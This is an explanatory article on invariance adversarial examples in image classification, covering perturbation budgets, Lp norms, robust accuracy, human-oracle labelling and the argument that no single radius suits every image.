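# Invariance adversarial examples and the upper limit of perturbation budgets

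## Perturbation budgets and the assumption behind them

An invariance adversarial example is an image that someone has altered until it shows something else, although an image classifier still gives it the old label. For instance, a few strokes turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the classifier still labels it 3. Most research on adversarial robustness deals with the opposite failure, in which a change too small to matter to any person changes the classifier's label. The usual remedy is to build classifiers that keep the same label under every change up to a fixed size, called the perturbation budget. If the budget is large enough to include changes like the one from 3 to 5, a classifier that keeps the same label will mislabel the altered images.

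### Classifiers and small changes

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. It receives the image as a list of pixel values, which by convention run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Most of the research uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships and frogs. ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 narrow classes, many of them dog breeds.

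Neural networks can classify unaltered test images very accurately and still do very badly on images that someone has altered on purpose. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define a sensitivity adversarial example as an input x* that lies within a distance ε of a correctly classified input x and that the classifier f labels differently, so f(x*) ≠ f(x). Random noise causes far fewer errors, even when it is much larger than the adversarial change (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*).

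*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how a tiny change to an image can make a model mislabel it. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If an image has n values and the weights have an average size of m, moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by ε·m·n. Each change may be invisible, but their effects on the score add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changes of 8/255 move the score by about 96 times the average size of a weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves every value by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks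 mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images.

### Norms and the budget

Researchers use Lp norms to measure whether a change is within a distance ε. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) gives the three common ones for images. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The L0 norm is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much.

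The L0, L2 and L∞ norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Changing one pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3 gives a perturbation with L0 size 1, L2 size 0.3 and L∞ size 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 raises the L0 size to 784 and the L2 size to 8.4, but the L∞ size is still 0.3, even though the second change is more visible. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) already criticized the L∞ norm for this.

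The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that an evaluation allows. All the images within the budget of an image x make up the ball of radius ε around x (for the L∞ norm, the "ball" is really a box). Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, a dark grey pixel of value 0.2 can take any value between 0.169 and 0.231. On the 0 to 255 scale that image files use, this means any value from 43 to 59 in place of 51, which is hard to notice. Under a budget of 0.3, the same pixel can take any value from 0 (black) to 0.5 (mid-grey), since no pixel can be darker than black. The attacker can change all the pixels at once within the same budget, and chooses each change separately.

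A claim of robustness means little without a norm and a radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, includes both in its specification of robustness.

### Robust error and how researchers estimate it

The standard measure is the robust error, the expected worst case over the ball. Tramèr and colleagues define it by a formula equivalent to this one, in which the bold 1 stands for 1 when the statement in braces is true and for 0 otherwise:

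$$R(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\Delta\,:\,\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

In the formula, x is a test image with label y, drawn from the data distribution. The image counts as an error if any perturbation Δ within the budget makes the classifier return a label other than y. Averaging over images gives the error rate. Robust accuracy is the share of images that remain, which the classifier labels y for every Δ in the budget. The formula uses the original image's label y for every Δ.

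Nobody can test every perturbation Δ. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice it is feasible only for small cases. Random sampling can miss rare faults that an attacker who searches for them may find at once. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion.

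Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack searches the ball for a perturbation that changes the model's label. A better search might succeed where this one failed, so an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Stronger attacks can lower that bound. For *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network that scored 95.6% against the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. They also tested the same network with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the image back into the ball after each one. It scored 93.2% against 40 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random starting points.

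An attack suite runs several different attacks so that a defence cannot pass by defeating only one of them. The most common is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack that queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

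A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the model's answer stays the same everywhere in the ball around a given image, so it gives a lower bound on the model's robustness, often a very cautious one. Tramèr and colleagues describe an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. This means that for 87% of the test images, the model returns the original label under every perturbation up to that size. The proof covers only the model's output, not what the perturbed image looks like to a person.

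Adversarial training is the main way to raise these scores. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a two-level game. An inner search finds, for each training image, the perturbation within the budget that most increases the model's error, and an outer loop adjusts the model to reduce its error on those worst cases. On CIFAR-10 their network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest direct attack. During training, each perturbed image is given the label of the clean one. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier compared adversarial training to asking a person to label new points, except that a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points replaces the person. Copying the label is safe when the budget is very small, but when it is large someone has to check that the label is still correct.

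### Where the customary budgets came from

Most published robustness scores use one of a few L∞ budgets.

| Data set | Customary L∞ budget | Range open to a pixel of value 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.169 to 0.231 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 0.184 to 0.216 |

The first argument for an L∞ budget was based on limited measurement precision. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits and lose any difference smaller than 1/255, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not react to changes below that threshold. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* called this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". The argument also cannot justify the budgets in the table, which are about 76, 8 and 4 times the threshold.

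For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 and gave a second argument in a footnote: the pixels are close to binary, either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits after changes within a range of width 0.5. This claim about what people see is much stronger than the point about 8 bits. Kurakin and colleagues tried 0.3, among other values, when they re-examined that MNIST classifier. Mądry and colleagues then used 0.3 for MNIST and 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, for CIFAR-10. They wanted the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images, and chose the L∞ ball, which they considered a natural notion and which others had recently studied. They listed the two values among the training settings, with the step size and the number of iterations.

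The ImageNet budget has a less consistent history. Kurakin and colleagues tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255 in their adversarial training on ImageNet. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) used 4/255 because "free" adversarial training, an earlier method that needed less computation, had done so. Other papers used different budgets for a time. For example, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) trained at 0.3 on MNIST but at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on a reduced ImageNet.

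RobustBench, a public leaderboard, did much to standardize perturbation budgets. Croce and colleagues set them at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, taking both from earlier papers that, in their account, had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still uses 8/255 as its example of a fixed training budget. As far as the record shows, researchers have mostly adopted these figures from one another. This is useful because it makes scores comparable, but it isn't evidence that people would give every image within the budget its original label.

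### The assumption and the oracle

The robust error formula only makes sense if no perturbation within the budget changes the true class of the image. Carlini and colleagues write that the definition assumes small changes, under the chosen measure, do not alter the true class. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explicitly make the same assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They used an unusually large budget, 32 out of 255 on ImageNet photographs, but kept it small enough that a person with unlimited viewing time would still see the original class.

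Researchers make this assumption instead of checking it for practical reasons. Without some limit on the change, an attacker could paint a different object into the picture, and the test would be meaningless. The natural limit would be that the change must not matter to a human viewer, but *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) concedes that "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define rigorously and adopts an L∞ bound instead. A computer can check a norm bound instantly. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them on the grounds that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. This is a good argument for testing at small budgets, but it does not support increasing them.

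Some budgets are plainly too large. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover a label. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* uses budgets of 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on the reduced ImageNet to make changes visible, and describes them as large enough to truly change an image's class. For budgets between these and the harmless ones, someone has to look at the perturbed images to judge whether their class has changed.

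Tramèr and colleagues assume an oracle 𝒪, a function that returns the true class of any possible input, including perturbed images that would never appear in a data set. For inputs that show nothing recognisable, it returns ⊥ ("no class"). On the original data, its output always matches the label. They use the oracle to give the broadest definition of an adversarial example, which is any input x* made so that f(x*) ≠ 𝒪(x*), regardless of its distance from any other input. In practice, the oracle is a group of people who look at the image and name what they see.

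Treating human judgement as the correct answer is a convention, and Elsayed and colleagues have doubts about it. They point out that a mistake is not the same as a departure from human judgement, since whether a number is prime does not depend on what people guess. They also find it philosophically difficult to say what the real class is of an image that isn't a picture of a real object, and a perturbed photograph usually isn't one. The difficulty is milder for handwritten digits, because a digit is more or less whatever readers take it to be.

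The robust error formula can conflict with the oracle. Suppose the ball around a test image of a 3 contains an image that people read as a 5. The formula still uses the label 3, so it would count an error against a classifier that agreed with the oracle everywhere. A classifier that returned "3" throughout the ball would get full credit despite being wrong about the 5. Human labellers have found such images on MNIST within commonly used budgets, so high robust accuracy at those budgets does not necessarily mean that a classifier agrees with the oracle.

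## What an invariance adversarial example is

Tramèr and colleagues start from a classifier f and a test image x that f labels correctly, so that f(x) = 𝒪(x). An invariance adversarial example for x, within a budget ε, is an image x* that meets three conditions:

1. f(x*) = f(x): the model's label stays the same.
2. 𝒪(x*) ≠ 𝒪(x) and 𝒪(x*) ≠ ⊥: the true class changes, and the new image still has a class.
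3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε: the change fits within the budget.

In their example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST 3 turns it into a 5, but models that are too invariant still label it 3. Under the L0 norm, this change falls within the budgets that robustness papers typically report, but the image may fail the distance condition under another norm. If even one of the 20 pixels goes from blank to full ink, the L∞ size of the change is 1, more than three times the customary MNIST budget of 0.3. An image is therefore an invariance adversarial example only relative to a particular model, norm and radius.

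### Why each condition is there

The definition requires f to label x correctly because a wrong label can become right when the true class changes. For example, if a model labels a 3 as a 5 and someone redraws the 3 as a real 5, the model is right to keep its label. If the model starts out right, keeping its label after the true class changes always makes it wrong, since f(x*) = f(x) = 𝒪(x) ≠ 𝒪(x*).

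The first condition excludes images for which the model's prediction changes to a wrong label. If a 3 is altered into a 5 and the model's prediction switches from 3 to 8, the model disagrees with the oracle, so the image is an adversarial example in the broadest sense. But it isn't an invariance adversarial example, because the model did react to the change.

The second condition excludes images that belong to no class, because these classifiers must return one of the listed classes and cannot answer ⊥. Without this condition, a uniform mid-grey image would count against every such classifier. A digit classifier has to give the grey image some label, say 8. The grey image is within an L∞ distance of 0.5 of every possible image, so it would be an invariance adversarial example for every correctly labelled 8 at that budget, however well the classifier reads digits.

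Without the third condition, the perturbation budget, finding an invariance adversarial example would be trivial. Given an 8, an attacker could search the test set for another digit that the model mislabels as 8. That one image would count as an invariance adversarial example for every 8 in the collection, even though it is unaltered and already included in the ordinary error rate. The budget restricts the failure to the neighbourhood of x, which is also the region that a robustness score or certificate covers. If the budget is so small that no perturbation within it changes the true class, it contains no invariance adversarial examples.

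Only the first condition depends on the model, so people can label a set of altered images once and researchers can test any number of models on it. Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments this way. But the second condition needs an oracle, so a computer alone cannot check whether an image meets the definition.

### Earlier definitions and other names

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term with an earlier definition that had no budget and a stricter requirement of sameness. A neural network works in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. The final list, the logits, holds one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The 2018 definition lets G stand for the network up to any chosen layer, for the logits, or for the label, and requires a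 different image x* with G(x*) = G(x) but another true class. Agreement at a hidden layer is the most demanding version, because all later layers, and therefore the label, then agree too. Two images with the same label usually have different logits.

Their oracle always names a class, so ⊥ does not arise. They also do not require the network to label x correctly.

Without a budget, the same error can count as both kinds of adversarial example, as Jacobsen and colleagues set out in a pair of equations. Suppose the network labels x*, an image of a 5, as a 3. Compared with a correctly labelled 5, x* has the same true class but a different label, so it is a sensitivity adversarial example. Compared with a correctly labelled 3, it has the same label but a different true class, so it is also an invariance adversarial example. For them, the two names describe two ways of reaching the same errors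 from different starting images. A budget makes the distinction more substantial, because the starting image must lie close to x*. Even then, x* can be both kinds if it lies within ε of a correctly labelled 3 and of a correctly labelled 5.

A year before the 2020 paper, the same five researchers published an intermediate version of the definition in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). It kept the choice of layer but added that an algorithm must have made x* from a legitimate test input. They meant this to exclude images that the model gets wrong without any attacker, but as written it doesn't quite do so, because an algorithm could look up a misclassified test image and return it. The definition still had no budget and no ⊥, although their MNIST experiments did limit the size of the changes.

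A simple example from the 2019 paper shows why sensitivity and invariance need separate tests. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no sensitivity adversarial examples, because no perturbation can change its output. But every image of another class is an unbounded invariance adversarial example for the images it classifies correctly.

The other example has an exact oracle, so the labels are indisputable. Points in 500 dimensions lie on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and each sphere is a class. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It classifies nearly all ordinary test points correctly. An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and stretch only the ten ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere. For a typical point this takes an L2 change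 of about 0.7, and the classifier's answer cannot change because it ignores those coordinates. On the outer sphere, an attacker can shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and stretch the other ten, which changes the answer while the point stays on its own sphere. Sensitivity attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance attacks fail on the outer one. Anyone who ran only one kind of attack would therefore wrongly conclude that one of the classes was safe.

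*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar definition in statistical terms. If 3 is the class of interest, a 3 that the model labels 8 is a false negative, or type II error, and an 8 that the model labels 3 is a false positive, or type I error. They redrew a 3 as an 8, and an MNIST classifier with 98.64% test accuracy still labelled it 3. They require the model and the oracle to agree on the starting image, but they set no perturbation budget because they expected such attacks to need a large change. The change from 3 to 5 is large for a reader, but it alters only 20 pixels.

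Tang and colleagues also explain why fixing one fault need not fix the other. In their toy problem, the oracle classifies points by features 1 and 2, while a classifier fits the training data perfectly using features 1 and 3. Moving a point along feature 3 changes the classifier's answer but not the true class, and moving it along feature 2 changes the true class but not the classifier's answer. A defence that stops the classifier from using feature 3 does not make it use feature 2, and they suspected that such defences could make this problem worse.

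For text, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the two kinds "fickle" and "obstinate", and other researchers have written of over-sensitive and over-stable models. Their definition of an obstinate example has the same structure as that of Tramèr and colleagues, except that a set of permitted edits replaces the norm. The attacker may swap one word per sentence for its antonym. One of their models, which judged whether two questions were duplicates, correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a rewording at 92.2% confidence. When "difference" was changed to "sameness", it still called the pair duplicates, at 97.6%. An antonym swap does not always change the right answer. For example, changing "great" to "bad" in a sentence about the weather may leave it the same, so neither a permitted edit nor a norm bound guarantees what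 the true class will be.

### Four cases and three ways of scoring them

A perturbation can change the model's answer, the true class, both, or neither. The table shows these four cases for an image of a 3 that the model initially labels correctly.

| Model's answer | True class | What has happened | Score against the original label | Score against the new true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays 3 | stays 3 | the model ignores a harmless change | right | right |
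| becomes 5 | stays 3 | sensitivity adversarial example | wrong | wrong |
| stays 3 | becomes 5 | invariance adversarial example | right | wrong |
| becomes 5 | becomes 5 | the model follows a real change | wrong | right |

Robust accuracy scores the last two rows incorrectly because it uses the original label. The two errors don't cancel out, since both favour a model that never changes its answer. The formal definition of a sensitivity adversarial example has the same flaw because it doesn't use the oracle's label for the perturbed image. If the true class changes from 3 to 5, a model that correctly changes its prediction to 5 still has a sensitivity adversarial example under this definition.

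*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature's definitions of an adversarial example into three kinds. They compare the model's answer on the perturbed input with its answer on the original input ("prediction change"), the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance"), or the true label of the perturbed input ("error region"). Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition. The three definitions agree if the model is right on every original input and no perturbation changes the true label. Otherwise they can differ a great deal, and only the error-region definition guarantees that a perfect classifier counts as perfectly robust.

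Diochnos and colleagues studied a problem simple enough to calculate this exactly. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true rule returns "yes" if certain bits are all 1 and "no" otherwise. Suppose the true rule checks 10 bits and a learning algorithm has found the same rule. Changing the learned rule's answer takes about 5 bit flips on average, so its robustness is about 5 under the prediction-change definition. But the correct answer changes whenever the learned rule's answer does, so the learned rule never makes a mistake and its error-region robustness is infinite.

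The discrepancy can also make a bad classifier look robust. Suppose the true rule checks only 2 bits, and the learned rule checks those 2 and 18 others. The learned rule returns "yes" only when all 20 bits are 1, so it almost always returns "no". An attacker needs almost 8 flips on average to make it fail if failure is judged by the original true label, but only about 1 if it is judged by the new true label. Setting the 2 relevant bits to 1 makes "yes" the right answer, while the learned rule still returns "no". These flipped strings are invariance adversarial examples, and the usual score overstates the learned rule's robustness about eightfold.

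Researchers nevertheless score against the original label, mainly because it is the only label they have. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists the same three rules, notes that the error-region rule is usually impossible to measure without labels for the perturbed points, and adopts the original label. This is a reasonable way to estimate robustness, but Diochnos and colleagues had already argued for keeping the definition of robustness separate from the method of estimating it.

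*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) removes one of the two scoring mistakes. It counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the true label stays the same and the input stays within the task's domain, so it doesn't penalize a model for correctly changing its prediction when the true class changes. But because it excludes class changes, it also misses cases where the model wrongly keeps its old prediction. Detecting these invariance failures requires comparing the prediction with the new true class.

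### Where the definition is hard to apply

#### Images that nobody can name

Networks often give confident labels to images that people cannot recognise. The best-known examples are fooling images, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced in 2015 by evolutionary search, as Borji (2026) recounts in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. Borji's own method starts from an ordinary photograph and looks for a perturbation of at least a given size that leaves the model's label unchanged. On CIFAR-10 the objects turn into coloured noise. He showed such images to five people, who could choose a class or "cannot tell". At L2 sizes of 12 and 16 they chose "cannot tell" in 78% and 83% of trials and named the original class in 9% and 8%. The model kept the original label every time. The pilot was small, with 23 judgements at the first size and 12 at the second, but the drop in recognition is too large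 to be due to sampling chance.

These images differ from invariance adversarial examples in that the perturbation has a minimum size instead of a maximum, and the oracle's answer is mostly ⊥ instead of another class. The second difference matters more. When a 3 has become a 5, the model failed to give an available correct answer, but when a frog has become noise, none of the ten available answers is correct and the model's error is its confidence. The reason for excluding ⊥ no longer applies to a classifier that may decline to answer, because declining would be correct and "frog" would be an ordinary mistake.

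Unreadable images still affect robust accuracy. If the perturbation budget includes some of them, a model is scored as correct for keeping the original label, which no longer describes the image, and as incorrect for switching to a label that fits no worse.

#### Images on which people disagree

The oracle returns exactly one answer, but a group of people may give several, so Tramèr and colleagues needed a rule for turning votes into a class. They counted an altered image as successful if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new label. For 18 of the 100 digits they altered under the L0 norm, labellers did not reach 70% agreement on any label. When they tested models, however, they divided the images by plurality, using whichever label got the most votes. Suppose 45% of people read an image as a 5, 40% as a 3, and the rest as something else. There is no consensus under the 70% rule, but under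 the plurality rule the image is a 5 and a model that answers 3 is wrong. The definition allows either rule, so the number of invariance adversarial examples depends on which one is used.

Disagreement is also different from ⊥. People can be quite sure that an image shows no digit, and they can be unable to choose between two plausible digits. Diochnos and colleagues made the related point that "I do not know" would have been a natural answer to many of the images that Elsayed and colleagues showed people for a fraction of a second. That answer may reflect the viewing time more than the image.

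Photographs can also cause disagreement, because people may agree about what is in the picture but not about which object the label refers to. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues includes a picture whose label changes from tennis ball to strawberry when someone removes the ball. They concede that the case is ambiguous, because the original contains both objects. The definition assumes that the data set's label and the oracle's answer match before the image is changed, and that assumption is doubtful for a photograph like this one.

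#### Changes that only a few people see

Suppose that two labellers in ten read an altered 3 as a 5. Under both the 70% rule and the plurality rule, the image is still a 3. A model that keeps the label 3 is right, and a model that switches to 5 has a sensitivity adversarial example, although it agrees with a fifth of the labellers. Counting this as an error is harsh, because people rarely disagree about unaltered digits. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the labellers agreed on 98 of 100 clean test images, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. A perturbation that makes a fifth of labellers see a 5 has therefore altered something that matters, even if the true class is unchanged under both rules. Scoring a model by the share of people who agree with it would preserve this information, which the four-case table loses by treating the true class as either changed or unchanged.

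#### Different images with the same response

A network can give exactly the same output for two images that look different to people. Such images are metamers for that network, a term from the study of colour vision. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues made metamers using a network that can also run backwards. Its final layer holds the logits and a large remainder that plays no part in choosing the label. They combined the logits from one image with the remainder from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first, so on ImageNet it also had the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

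Metamers are a fault only when the oracle assigns the two images to different classes, in which case they are invariance adversarial examples under the 2018 definition. Two different-looking 3s with the same logits are also metamers, but a digit classifier is supposed to ignore the difference between them. The 2020 definition also requires a small distance between the images, which swapping the remainder does not ensure. However, it does not require identical logits. If a small change turns a 3 into a 5 and the model's confidence in 3 falls from 99% to 60%, the label is still 3 and the image qualifies.

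The 2019 paper uses a deliberately crude classifier to construct images that satisfy both definitions. The classifier rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1, with the cut at 0.5, before passing the image to a neural network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding reduces accuracy only slightly, and it makes the classifier highly robust under the L∞ norm. But an attacker can take a 1 and draw the extra strokes of a 4 in a grey just below 0.5, so that people see a 4. Rounding erases the strokes and makes the two images identical, so every layer of the network responds to them in the same way. The perturbation fits within an L∞ budget of 0.5.

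## Why one radius cannot suit every image

Whether a perturbation budget admits images like that grey 4 depends on how far the starting image lies from the nearest image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues define this distance for a test image x with true class y:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\|\;:\;\mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

The label-changing distance of an image x is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people see another class. Perturbations that only make the image unreadable do not count. The distance depends on the norm used to measure it. If changing 20 pixels turns an image of a 3 into a 5, the image's label-changing distance is at most 20 under the L0 norm.

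It is "at most" 20 because some smaller change might also change the class. A class-changing perturbation gives an upper limit on ε*(x), but people cannot look at every image in the ball to rule out a smaller one. Human labellers can therefore show that a budget is too large for an image, but not that it is small enough.

### The trade-off argument

The argument of Tramèr and colleagues concerns a single image x and rests on three premises:

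1. People can assign a class to perturbed images, and the nearest image of another class, x₂, lies at distance ε*(x).
2. Some image x₁ has the same class as x but lies farther from x than x₂ does.
3. To be robust at x, a model must keep the label y everywhere within one radius ε of x, and it need do nothing else.

If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball correctly excludes x₂, but it also excludes x₁. A model can then be fully robust at this radius and still mislabel x₁, even though the change from x to x₁ is harmless. If ε is at least ε*(x), the ball contains x₂, so a robust model must give x₂ the wrong label y, which makes x₂ an invariance adversarial example. No value of ε both protects x₁ and lets the model label x₂ correctly.

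A model that is robust at x within a large radius must misclassify x₂, whereas one that is robust within a small radius may or may not misclassify x₁, because it could label x₁ correctly for reasons unrelated to the robustness requirement. Because the large-radius failure affects only models that are robust at x, Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, which they considered the only image data set on which anyone had trained models with strong robustness at sizeable budgets.

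They call the problem in the second premise distance-oracle misalignment. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, every image of the same class is closer to x than any image outside the class, and misaligned otherwise. This condition is very strict, because it requires every photograph of a frog to be closer to a given frog photograph than any photograph of a ship, whatever the background, pose or lighting.

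The definition of alignment also counts unreadable images as outside the class, although ε*(x) ignores them. A distance could therefore be misaligned solely because a smudge is closer to a 3 than another 3 is, which would not produce the trade-off. For the argument to hold, some change that preserves the class must be larger than a change that turns the image into another recognizable class.

### A picture with two pixels

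Suppose an image has two pixels, left and right, and people call it "bright" if the left pixel is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. Let x have a left pixel of 0.3 and a right pixel of 0, so its true class is "dark". Raising the left pixel by 0.2 makes the image bright, so ε*(x) is 0.2 under both the L2 and the L∞ norm. Raising the right pixel by 0.9 leaves the image dark, although that change is more than four times as large.

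A classifier that outputs "bright" if either pixel is at least 0.5 passes the test with a budget of 0.1, because it outputs "dark" everywhere in the ball around x. But if the right pixel rises to 0.9, it wrongly outputs "bright".

With a budget of 0.4, a robust model must still label the image "dark" when the left pixel rises to 0.6, which is also wrong. A perfect classifier, which looks only at the left pixel, would change its label there and fail the robustness test. To cover every change to the right pixel, the budget would have to be 1. Under the L∞ norm, a ball of that radius contains every possible two-pixel image, so a robust model would have to label them all dark. Switching to the L0 norm does not help, because a change to either pixel has size 1.

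### Digits and photographs

Ordinary images have the same problem. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight, barely noticeable shift or rotation can be very large under an Lp norm. Suppose the 3 that becomes a 5 is 20 rows tall, and someone moves the whole digit one pixel sideways. In every row, the ink enters a blank pixel on one side and leaves a pixel on the other, so at least 40 pixels change, twice the number needed to turn the 3 into a 5. An L0 budget of 25, which Tramèr and colleagues used to measure the robustness of MNIST models, includes the 5 but excludes the shifted 3.

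In their ImageNet example, they replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, a change with a norm of 22. For each photograph they also made a random perturbation with the same L2 norm, which they describe as imperceptible.

These sizes can be equal because the L2 norm adds up squared changes wherever they occur. If the goldfinch photograph is 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, it has 150,528 values. Noise of L2 size 19, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.05, or 12/255. A new object that changes the values it covers by about 0.3 each has the same L2 size if it covers about 4,000 values, which is a patch of about 37 by 37 pixels, or less than 3% of the picture. Tramèr and colleagues expect this problem in any data set with small objects, because covering a small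 object takes only a small L2 change.

A budget of 18 excludes both the pineapple and the noise. A budget of 20 includes both, so a robust model must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. Noise of size 19.5 would look no different from noise of size 19, so a harmless change can be larger than the one that changes the class, as the argument requires.

However, the example does not show that the usual ImageNet budget, an L∞ radius of 4/255, is too large. In a photograph of this size, that budget allows an L2 change of at most about 6, less than a third of the change that produced the pineapple.

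*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* shows four changes to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave it a rose hip, while the fourth change gives it another class. In the same paper's test of 150 ordinary corruptions (30 types at five strengths each) on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, many corruptions were as large under the L∞ norm as the differences between photographs of different classes. Any L∞ limit low enough to exclude the class changes would therefore also exclude many harmless corruptions.

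### A perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. Replacing the Lp norm with a better distance is therefore not an easy way to remove the problem.

The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest labelled example. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for handwritten digits. They choose one example of each digit, ten images in all. To classify a new image, they measure its distance to each of the ten and return the label of the closest. If the new image is a 3, the example 3 shares its class and the other nine examples do not. By the definition of alignment, the example 3 is closer than any of the others, so the answer is correct. The same holds for every readable digit.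 (The published proof takes a longer route through limits of sequences, but the definition is enough.)

Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. Images of the same class are then always closer to each other than to images of any other class. This distance would be useless for testing robustness, because anyone who could compute it would already have the perfect classifier.

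Tramèr and colleagues conclude that in general nobody can hope to have an aligned distance. That is sensible practical advice, but the lemma proves only that two tasks are equally hard, not that either is impossible. It also covers only perfect alignment, which is a demanding condition, since ten labelled images would then be enough to classify every readable digit. The lemma does not estimate how many errors a slightly misaligned distance would cause.

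A robustness test also requires much less than alignment. Every image within the radius must have the same class as the original, but the radius doesn't have to include every image of that class. An Lp norm can meet this weaker condition for a given image whenever ε is below ε*(x).

### Small budgets as a necessary condition

The usual defence of Lp budgets relies on this weaker condition. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp perturbations "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe it as a minimal requirement for using models safely in security-critical settings. Carlini and colleagues defend small budgets on similar grounds.

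The defence is consistent with all three premises. A small radius does leave harmless changes like x₁ unprotected, but a minimal test need not cover them. The trade-off argument does not contradict this. It shows that robustness at any one radius is not the whole of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues write that aiming for Lp robustness "may be inherently futile" for making models robust to arbitrary adversarial examples. That is a fair criticism of Lp robustness as a complete goal, but too harsh for its use as a check.

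The defence works only if ε stays below ε*(x). In the two-pixel case, the perfect classifier passes at a budget of 0.1 and fails at 0.4, so a good classifier need not pass at 0.4. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) traces the norm-ball error rate to the assumption that small changes never alter the class.

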